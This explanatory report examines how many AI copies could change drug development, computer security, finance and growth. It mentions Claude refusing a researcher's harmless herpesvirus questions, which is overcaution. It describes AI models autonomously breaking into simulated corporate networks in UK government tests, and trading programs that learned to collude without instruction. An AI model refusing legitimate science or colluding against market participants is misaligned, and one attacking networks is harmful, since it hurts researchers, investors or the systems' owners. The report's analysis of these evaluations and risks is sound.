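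Zasocitinib is much closer to patients. It is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, a skin disease, and Takeda (2026) tested it in two Phase 3 trials of 693 and 1,108 people. After 16 weeks, 71.4% and 69.2% of those taking it had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 10.7% and 12.6% on placebo. In a comparison with Sotyktu, an approved drug that acts on the same target, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 14% on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

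Zasocitinib is weaker evidence for AI than rentosertib, though. The company Nimbus found the molecule by combining physics simulations with machine learning, and researchers already knew its target. In an interview with PharmaVoice, Nimbus's head of research declined to call zasocitinib the first AI drug, because the molecule dates from 2020.

Timetables are uncertain even before trials begin, as Isomorphic Labs shows. Hassabis had said the company would have drugs in trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). When it raised $5 billion in November 2026, the company was still "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Huxiu's *诺奖得主，融了330亿* (2026) confirms that none of Isomorphic's drugs had reached people, and notes setbacks at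 Exscientia and Recursion, two earlier AI drug companies.

These drugs come from older AI systems, so they provide little evidence of what a far more capable model could discover. They are better evidence of how long trials take, because that hasn't depended much on how researchers found the drug.

### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

Statistics supports Amodei's point that drugs with large effects need smaller trials. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

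patients per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's average effect divided by how much patients normally differ from one another. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group. A strong one with a d of 0.8 needs about 25.

Teslo replies that a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trial are separate. Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, is the best example. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for it, and 83.7% of the drugs that reach Phase 3 succeed. Yet these trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers must wait for enough patients to break a bone. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

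Both arguments are partly right, because a drug can be very likely to work and still work only moderately well. Suppose 1% of untreated patients break a bone each year and a new drug prevents every fracture. In a one-year trial with 600 treated and 600 untreated people, the expected result is six fractures, all in the untreated group, just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. A trial of a perfect drug would therefore need roughly a tenth as many people as usual and far less time. But leaving high-risk patients untreated would be unethical when good drugs exist, and showing that a new drug is better than those takes a larger trial.

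COVID vaccines could be tested faster than osteoporosis drugs because the virus was spreading quickly, and within a few months enough people in the placebo groups had caught it to show that the vaccines worked. A vaccine that worked just as well against a rare disease could take years to prove effective.

Even a drug with a large effect can need large trials, as zasocitinib did. The difference between 71% and 11% is so big that about ten patients per group could have shown that the drug beats a placebo. Takeda has tested it on nearly 3,000 people, partly to compare it with other drugs, check that the benefit lasts, and assess its safety. In the first 16 weeks, 3.0% of patients taking zasocitinib had a serious medical problem, compared with under 1% on placebo, and distinguishing 3% from 1% takes several hundred people per group. If the FDA approves the drug in March 2027, that will be about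 seven years after Nimbus identified the molecule.

A drug for a fatal disease could reach patients with less safety data than a psoriasis pill. Regulators would presumably want more data than for either of these before approving an anti-ageing drug that healthy people would take for decades.

### Recruiting patients faster

Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial treats each patient for one year, but according to the trial registry, results are expected 37 months after the first dose. Most of the other 25 months are spent recruiting patients, waiting for the last of them to finish and analysing the data. If enrolment and analysis took a month each, the trial would take about 14 months. Recruitment is also slow for GB-0895, which the first patient received in January 2026. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028.

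So a good part of the delay comes from organization rather than biology. AI can already help a little by matching patients to trials, choosing hospitals and drafting documents. Teslo expects these savings to stay small unless the rules change.

Trials of different drugs can also run at the same time, as Amodei assumes, but they compete for patients. Rentosertib's trial uses 47 centres to recruit about 320 people, or about seven per centre. Ten more drugs for the same disease would need ten times as many patients, from hospitals that already take a long time to fill one trial. Companies could recruit in more countries or compare several drugs with a single placebo group, but a thousand extra Phase 3 trials of 1,000 people each would still need a million volunteers.

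### Earlier answers and simulated patients

Researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by using a surrogate endpoint, which is an earlier measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. For example, they can measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. For the diseases that progress most slowly, surrogate endpoints could save more time than any improvement in recruitment.

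It also affects which diseases attract money. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that about 92% of FDA approvals in blood cancers relied on such early measures, compared with about half in solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. Faster discovery could widen this gap, since companies with many drug candidates would probably start with those they can test quickly. Drugs for ageing would come last, unless someone finds a measure that regulators trust.

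The effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years. According to Teslo, this was because different companies held the trial data, few funders wanted to pay for a measure that everyone could then use, and the approval process was long and opaque, not because of the science. AI could do the statistics faster, but it can't make companies share their data.

Amodei hopes that simulations will eventually predict results in people so well that researchers need fewer rounds of trials. Teslo objects that today's models are trained mostly on data from cells in dishes and from animals, which are poor guides to the human body. Better simulations need data from human trials. Small early trials would help most because they finish quickly and show how a drug behaves. This suggests prioritizing many more small human trials now over simply designing more molecules, because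 the trials could make AI much more useful in five years.

In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States, where the FDA also reviews them. The FDA has begun to loosen some of its rules. In April 2025, it announced plans to phase out animal tests for some drugs, starting with antibodies, and to accept computer models and tests on human cells instead. In June 2025, it introduced vouchers for drugs of national importance, which aim to shorten its final review to one or two months, down from the usual 10 to 12.

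The vouchers would cut less than a year from the six years in the earlier example. With both changes, a company would still need to show that its drug works in people, which takes most of the time. Nothing the FDA has announced would by itself make one-year development normal.

### AI in clinics

AI can reach patients much sooner by helping doctors use existing treatments. A hospital can start using a new program within weeks, and the best studies have measured the effects of such programs on large numbers of people.

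The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening with AI. The AI estimated the cancer risk for each scan, and most low-risk scans went to only one radiologist. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

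Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so the follow-up results in *The Lancet* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) are more informative than the number of cancers found. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often aggressive, affected 1.55 women per thousand in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, and it did, but it hasn't measured whether fewer women die.

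Language models have also been useful in general medicine. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, a partner of OpenAI. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of records found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others. Among their patients, 3.8% said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

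These gains are modest compared with curing most diseases, but they don't depend on a new drug passing its trials. In places with few doctors, a cheap assistant that prevents one error in six could plausibly do more good over the next five years than a drug now entering Phase 1.

### Misuse

The skills that help researchers design medicines could also help someone make a biological weapon. The best direct evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. The AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory.

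This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but they are well behind today's. Very few people in either group finished the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. It also tested beginners rather than trained biologists, who have the practical skills the participants lacked and might gain more from better designs.

Developers restrict access partly for this reason. In August 2026, Anthropic did not offer protein design or other risky biology to general users of Claude Fable 5. These limits also hinder ordinary science. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, told Mackenzie that Claude had refused to answer some of his team's questions about herpesviruses, although the work had nothing to do with weapons.

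AI could help design a vaccine within days, but the vaccine would still protect people more slowly than a virus used in an attack could infect them. People would have to test the vaccine, manufacture billions of doses, deliver them and wait for patients' immune systems to respond, while the virus would copy itself and spread through ordinary contact. If infections doubled every ten days and nothing slowed them, one case would become more than 100 million in nine months, the time regulators took to approve the first mRNA vaccines against COVID. Amodei thinks they could have been approved in about two months. At the same rate of spread, one case would have become 64 by then, but factories would still have had to make the doses.

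## Does faster AI work favour attackers or defenders of computers?

AI now finds security flaws in software much faster than people can repair them. This helps organizations that fix their own programs quickly but endangers the rest, probably until someone repairs or replaces their old systems.

Parallel AI work has met fewer physical limits in computer security than in any other field. Programs and their flaws exist entirely on computers, so an agent can often test a suspected flaw at once on a private copy, whereas a drug has to act on a patient's body. A thousand agents can also search a thousand programs without communicating, which avoids most of the coordination problems Trammell describes.

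Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, add that a cyberattack requires only a laptop, unlike making a biological weapon, which requires a laboratory. AI companies also have commercial reasons to train their models heavily on programming, and the same skills help find flaws in software. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled attackers has so far limited the number of attacks, since there have always been plenty of vulnerable targets. Copies of a capable model could end that shortage.

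### The UK's test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and lets AI models try to break into them without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version did better in May and also solved a simulated industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

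AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies, and AISI did not plant a way in.

| Network | Reported | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
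| Cooling Tower (industrial) | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A million dollars would pay for about 6,000 runs at $168 each, and they could all happen at the same time.

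Several conditions made it easier for the models to succeed. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. AISI had also noted in July that its test networks did not penalize models for setting off alerts.

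The lack of defenders is the best reason to doubt that the results would carry over to a well-run company, though they might carry over to a badly run one. In 2017, attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax, which took 76 days to notice, according to Murphy and Stone. An AI that took 15 hours could finish long before such a company reacted.

Tests on real software and hardware also show a sharp improvement, except on the hardest challenges. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63% of its easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both models scored higher on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

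AISI also measures time horizons for security tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated the horizon at 80% success was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. It adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks these skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. If so, developers can't easily build a model that excels at writing software without also making it good at hacking.

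### A flaw found before anyone relied on it

Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message or published a program. HAWK, an experimental signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, the AI model Mythos Preview found a better attack on it in 60 hours, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* puts the cost at about $100,000.

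The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. If a scheme's strength fell from 128 bits to 64, breaking it would take about 18 billion billion times less work.

Anthropic says no system in real use was at risk, and PostQuantum.com reported in September that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The repair would have been much harder if the flaw had come to light after millions of devices had adopted HAWK, because their owners would have had to update every one.

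Anthropic announced a second result the same day, a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside cryptographer's assessment, describes the two results as very different in quality, so counting such discoveries is a poor way to measure their importance.

### What defenders have found

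DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted 70 flaws in copies of real software projects. The seven teams' systems found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA also published rates of 86% and 68%, which match dividing by the final's 63 challenges instead of the 70 flaws. The comparable rates for the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%.

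The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for real flaws, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA's often-quoted cost of $152 is per successful task, and many of those successes must have been different teams solving the same problem. Dividing the total spending of $359,000 by the 72 different flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw. That is still cheap for a serious flaw, since companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a report.

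DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to work on important software outside the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by March 2026.

The next month, Anthropic began the largest defensive effort, Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to Mythos Preview. Within weeks, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

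### Why repairs take longer

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, although much of the internet depends on them. The number of serious flaws at each stage shows where the work piled up by 22 May 2026:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
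| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported 175 of the 530 flaws without checking them first, because maintainers asked it to. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard figures that Openwall (2026) reproduces.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the tiny number of patches "weird" and objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic says the number of patches is low because many of the reports had not reached the usual 90-day deadline for making details public, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers are overloaded.

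The last reason is a true bottleneck, because extra copies searching for flaws make it worse. Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Even good reports take time to sort. Of the 1,752 flaws people checked, 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs are slow mainly because of the work that follows writing a patch. In DARPA's final, the AI systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch. In open-source projects, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch, about 450 times as long. This comparison is loose because the flaws were different. But maintainers also have to check that a patch doesn't break anything else, and automatic tests don't catch every such problem.

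Organizations move much faster when they control the code. Customers of Claude Security, which companies use to check their own programs, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using a model that was already publicly available. The Linux kernel project, which has many professional contributors, patched over a thousand flaws in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

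Overlapping searches for flaws waste some effort. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's published records and found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. It also calculated that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings, and it expects more of the rest to become outdated before Anthropic reports them.

### Could defenders win in the long run?

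Defenders can search their own code before releasing it, and one repair can protect every user. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that when both sides increase their spending, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, but a program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find the same share of them independently. If that share is x, the attacker ends up with 100 × x × (1 − x) usable flaws. The last column of the table shows what happens if the defender repairs only half of what it finds:

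| Share each side finds | Usable flaws, all repairs made | Usable flaws, half of repairs made |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Better AI eventually leaves attackers with almost nothing to exploit if all repairs are made, but it only helps attackers if half the repairs are missing. Whether better AI favours defenders in the long run therefore depends more on repair than on which side has the better model.

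Two of the assumptions are doubtful. Attackers and defenders who use similar models will often find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first, usually the defender. But programs keep changing, and Murphy and Stone point out that new features and even security repairs can introduce flaws. They also cite a 2025 study by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce more software to defend, and more complex software, as well as tools for making it safer.

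### Old systems and slow updates

Murphy and Stone are most worried about what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. These organizations have been fairly safe because they weren't worth a skilled attacker's time. If an attack costs $10,000 and works one time in ten, it pays only against targets worth more than $100,000. If it cost $168, the price of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, that threshold would fall to $1,680. Real criminals have other costs, such as collecting the money and avoiding arrest, but many small firms would still become worth attacking.

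AI also shortens the time attackers need to exploit a flaw once it becomes public. Suppose they used to need 30 days, and a company installs updates after 60, leaving it exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 59 days. A company that updates after 14 days used to be safe, but would now be exposed for 13. This is why Murphy and Stone say that matching today's best defenders won't be enough.

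Many organizations are far from that standard. A UK government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Late updates caused serious damage even before AI could help attackers. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used, yet it hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

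Defenders also have less freedom to use AI. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this argument in September 2026, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. For example, an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target's computers, while a hospital can't let an agent restart its systems at will.

Until recently, the data on actual attacks gave this view little support. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved were new, so the attackers' gain so far seems to come from exploiting known problems faster and more cheaply, as Murphy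 and Stone predicted. The NCSC's statement doesn't show how much total damage has grown, since some attackers may simply have switched to AI tools.

Early-access programmes give defenders a head start, but it may be short. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind closed models on security tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. AISI warns that it may not hold for the latest jumps in ability. Even a longer head start might not help every company. Equifax was attacked in 2017, years after its own audit had recommended automatic patching.

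## What would many AI analysts change in finance?

Many AI analysts could make most financial services cheaper and faster. They would add much less to trading profits, because traders compete to exploit the same pricing mistakes. Markets could also become less stable if many funds run similar models that react to news in the same way.

Finance, like computer security, is done almost entirely on computers, so the work doesn't have to wait for slow physical processes such as cell growth. Both fields are also partly contests in which one side gains what the other loses.

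| Kind of work | What extra copies add | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Shorter queues | The number of customers with questions |
| Compliance (checking that the firm obeys the law) | More payments and documents checked | Staff who have to follow up alerts |
| Lending and insurance decisions | Faster answers, more applicants assessed | Firms compete for the same safe customers |
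| Research and modelling | More companies and deals studied | A second report on the same company adds little |
| Trading | Faster correction of wrong prices | Rivals who spot the same mistake share the profit |

In compliance, extra AI copies can shift the backlog from screening payments to reviewing alerts. Suppose 100 of a bank's million daily payments are fraudulent, and AI flags all of them plus 1% of the honest ones. Staff then get about 10,100 alerts a day, 99% of them false. More copies could investigate the alerts, but only if the bank lets them clear payments on their own.

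Lenders partly compete for the same borrowers. If a bank's AI picks out 1,000 safe borrowers whom a rival would have accepted anyway, the bank gains mostly at the rival's expense. Finding 1,000 good borrowers whom every lender had wrongly turned away would instead give those people loans they could not get before.

### A thousand copies and one cheap share

Suppose a share trades at $10 but is worth $11, and its price rises by $1 for every million shares bought. To keep the arithmetic simple, all buyers pay the final price. If only one fund's AI analyst spots the mistake, that fund makes the most money by buying 500,000 shares. This pushes the price to $10.50 and earns the fund 50 cents a share, or $250,000 in total.

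Now suppose a thousand copies find the same share, each working for a different fund. Every fund wants the others to hold back while it buys a little more itself. Together they buy about 999,000 shares, and the price ends up a tenth of a cent below $11. With N competing funds,

total profit = $1,000,000 × N / (N + 1)²

which comes to about $1,000 for a thousand funds, or $1 each. If the research costs more than that, most of them would have done better not to look. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made the general point in 1980: if prices were always right, nobody would pay for the research that corrects them.

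A single fund that owned all thousand copies would still make only $250,000 on this share. It would make more by having each copy study a different share, until other funds' copies had studied those shares too.

The profit comes from people who sold too cheaply, so it isn't new wealth either. The public gains a more accurate price, which helps investors direct money to the companies that can use it best. A thousand copies bring the price about 50 cents closer to the true value than one copy does, which is far from a thousandfold improvement.

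### How good are the analysts?

The company Vals AI tests AI models on the kind of questions an investment bank would give a second- or third-year analyst. The models can search company filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator. An answer that gets an essential fact wrong scores zero. In its *Finance Agent v2* (2026), the best model at the end of October was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with 65.4%. It took 16 minutes and cost $4.38 per question, so the thousand funds in the example would have spent $4,380 to share $1,000.

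The best scores were 85% for analysing company earnings but only 34.5% for building a financial model, a spreadsheet that projects a company's results and value. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.7% in October on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which covers only financial models and sets tasks that take experts at least five hours. The second test is easier to score well on because it supplies the source data and gives more credit for partly correct work.

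In the spreadsheets it built from scratch, Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of those on numbers. A formula can point to the right cells and still give the wrong result because of a mistake in an earlier step of the calculation. Extra copies can't do these steps simultaneously, though they could check one another's figures.

Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to design the strictest test, *BankerToolBench*, which has 100 tasks for junior staff. The tasks take people five hours on average and up to 21, and most require several matching files, such as a spreadsheet and a set of slides. Bankers judged none of the AI's work ready to send to their boss unchanged. The best of nine models, GPT-5.4, produced acceptable work, needing at most light edits, on about 16% of tasks.

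The same model did much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test across many occupations, but Lau and colleagues argue that GDPval's finance tasks leave out important steps, such as gathering background information and making judgement calls. Their results date from April, so newer models would probably do better.

*FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of investment research, found that AI had the most room for improvement in studying whole economies and in screening large numbers of companies. A team of AI agents might do better at screening, since each one could cover different companies. None of these tests measures whether an investor who followed the AI's advice would make money.

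### What financial firms use AI for

The best recent figures on agents come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, published in October 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports how much freedom firms give their agents:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
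| Act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act on their own under certain conditions | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

Fewer than one in ten surveyed firms expected AI agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The article also reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and participation was voluntary, so firms keen on AI may well be overrepresented.

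More UK financial firms use AI of some kind than use it to trade autonomously. The latest adoption figure is 86% (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*), up from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% two years before that.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 352 financial firms, along with regulators and AI suppliers. Among the firms, 79% were at least piloting AI to automate internal processes, 74% for customer support, 57% for detecting fraud and 54% for modelling credit risk. In most of these jobs, extra copies of an AI do extra useful work. Fewer firms have seen higher profits, with 40% reporting an increase because of AI and 43% reporting no change. More than half said the value of AI was hard to measure.

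### When similar models sell together

Suppose a thousand funds each hold $10 million of a company's shares, and each has a 5% chance of selling on any day. If they decide independently, about 50 sell each day, and almost never more than 80. If they all run the same model on the same data, none sell on 95% of days, and on the other 5% they all try to sell their combined $10 billion of shares at once. Average sales are the same in both cases, but when all the funds sell together there may be far too few buyers.

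Financial firms already depend on the same AI suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of them used OpenAI's models. These firms could still trade differently, because each can give a model its own data and instructions. But copies of one model often make similar choices, as Anthropic's team experiments showed.

Central banks are still gathering evidence. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers want to learn what makes the agents' decisions alike, whether that similarity worsens market stress and how to change the agents' behaviour.

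A different simulation shows that trading programs can cause problems by being too cautious. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) had several programs with private information about a share trade with one another repeatedly. The programs learned by trial and error which trades made money. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they kept earning more than they would have under normal competition.

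In the earlier example, this would be like a thousand funds together buying only 500,000 shares and splitting $250,000 instead of $1,000. The price would also be less accurate, because it would stop at $10.50.

Knowledge at Wharton describes two ways this happens. In one, the programs learn to punish a rival that trades too aggressively, for example by trading heavily until nobody makes a profit. In the other, they share a bias because they learn in the same way. They might all stop making large trades after a few unlucky losses. The second is the bigger worry with copies of one model, because it requires no strategy.

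Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs have no agreement or intent. The distinction matters in court, but other investors get equally bad prices either way. A better reason for caution is that the programs were much simpler than language models and repeatedly faced the same rivals. In a real market, a newcomer could buy the cheap shares the others left.

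### What regulators think

The Bank of England thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is still limited, but it wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. Its concern extends beyond trading to deposits, which banks could lose much faster than now if millions of savers had agents that looked for the best interest rate. Business Quarter reports that this could happen even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted.

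The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, warned in November 2024 that AI could lead firms to trade in similar ways and depend on a few suppliers. It has since drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI use, in areas such as testing, management oversight and incident handling. These mostly help a firm control its own AI, so many firms could follow all 12 and still sell at the same time.

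The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 expects AI to improve risk management and make assets easier to trade, but also to make markets faster and more volatile under stress.

### Could prices become more accurate?

Better analysis could calm markets, because a fund that recognizes a panic can buy what others are selling too cheaply. For that to work, some models have to disagree with the rest. If each copy's estimate of a share's value is typically off by $1, the average of N estimates is typically off by

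$1 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, 100 copies bring the error down to 10 cents. With a ρ of 0.25, it stays at about 50 cents even with a million copies. Four different models with unrelated errors, each running in many copies, would halve that to 25 cents.

Funds could use a variety of models without giving up much performance. On the Vals questions, the tenth-best model scored only about seven points below the best. But a fund cares more about its own results than about the market's stability, and if every fund picks the top-ranked model, that variety disappears.

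### What slows firms down

Regulators and financial firms disagree about who is responsible for a bad loan or a mistaken trade involving AI. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators would hold the regulated financial firm primarily responsible. Only 18% of those firms agreed, and many preferred to decide case by case. Responsibility is harder to assign when customers use their own AI agents. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, the bank needs to establish whose agent it was and what the customer had authorized. Some institutions have restricted these agents' access for now.

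Audit is a second obstacle. Banks normally test and document a model before they rely on it, which is easier with a fixed credit-scoring formula than with a language model that its supplier may soon replace. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers the Bank of England's meetings with banks and insurers, also lists traditional model testing and cautious risk departments as causes of delay.

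Confidential data limits how freely copies can work together. In the Cambridge survey, 41% of AI suppliers ran into restrictions on data sharing when they worked with clients. Banks also have to stop some departments from sharing confidential information with each other. If copies advising on a secret takeover shared notes with copies that trade stocks, the bank could be guilty of insider trading, so the shared memory that helps agent teams elsewhere could be illegal here.

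People also can't approve decisions as fast as many agents can propose them. A person who needs one minute per decision can approve 480 in an eight-hour day, while a thousand agents could propose that many in under a minute. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has questioned relying on a person to approve everything an agent does, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

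One compromise is to refer only the unusual cases to people. In a simulation in *From prompts to payments*, an AI agent managed a bank's cash by itself but referred odd or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person. This saves much labour, but the bank then depends on the agent to recognize the unusual cases.

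## How fast could the whole economy grow?

Economists who model advanced AI predict anything from slightly faster growth over the next fifty years to growth that rises sharply within six. They disagree mainly about how much the work AI can't do will hold back the rest of the economy. So far, US productivity is growing only a little faster than its long-run average, and the clearest effects on jobs are among young workers.

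Growth here means the yearly rise in GDP, the value of everything a country produces. US income per person has long grown by about 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. At 13% a year it would double in under six years, and at 30% in under three.

### Cheaper work or new technology

Copies of an AI could raise output in two ways. They could do existing work more cheaply, for example by handling an insurer's claims. They could also speed up the development of new technology, such as a better battery, which makes workers in many industries more productive. Amodei and Altman put more weight on new technology.

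In Epoch AI's 2025 article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of the gains will come from cheaper work. They start from US output per hour, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They estimate that public and private research together contributed 0.4 percentage points of that, or about 20%. Extra equipment and buildings contributed about half, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

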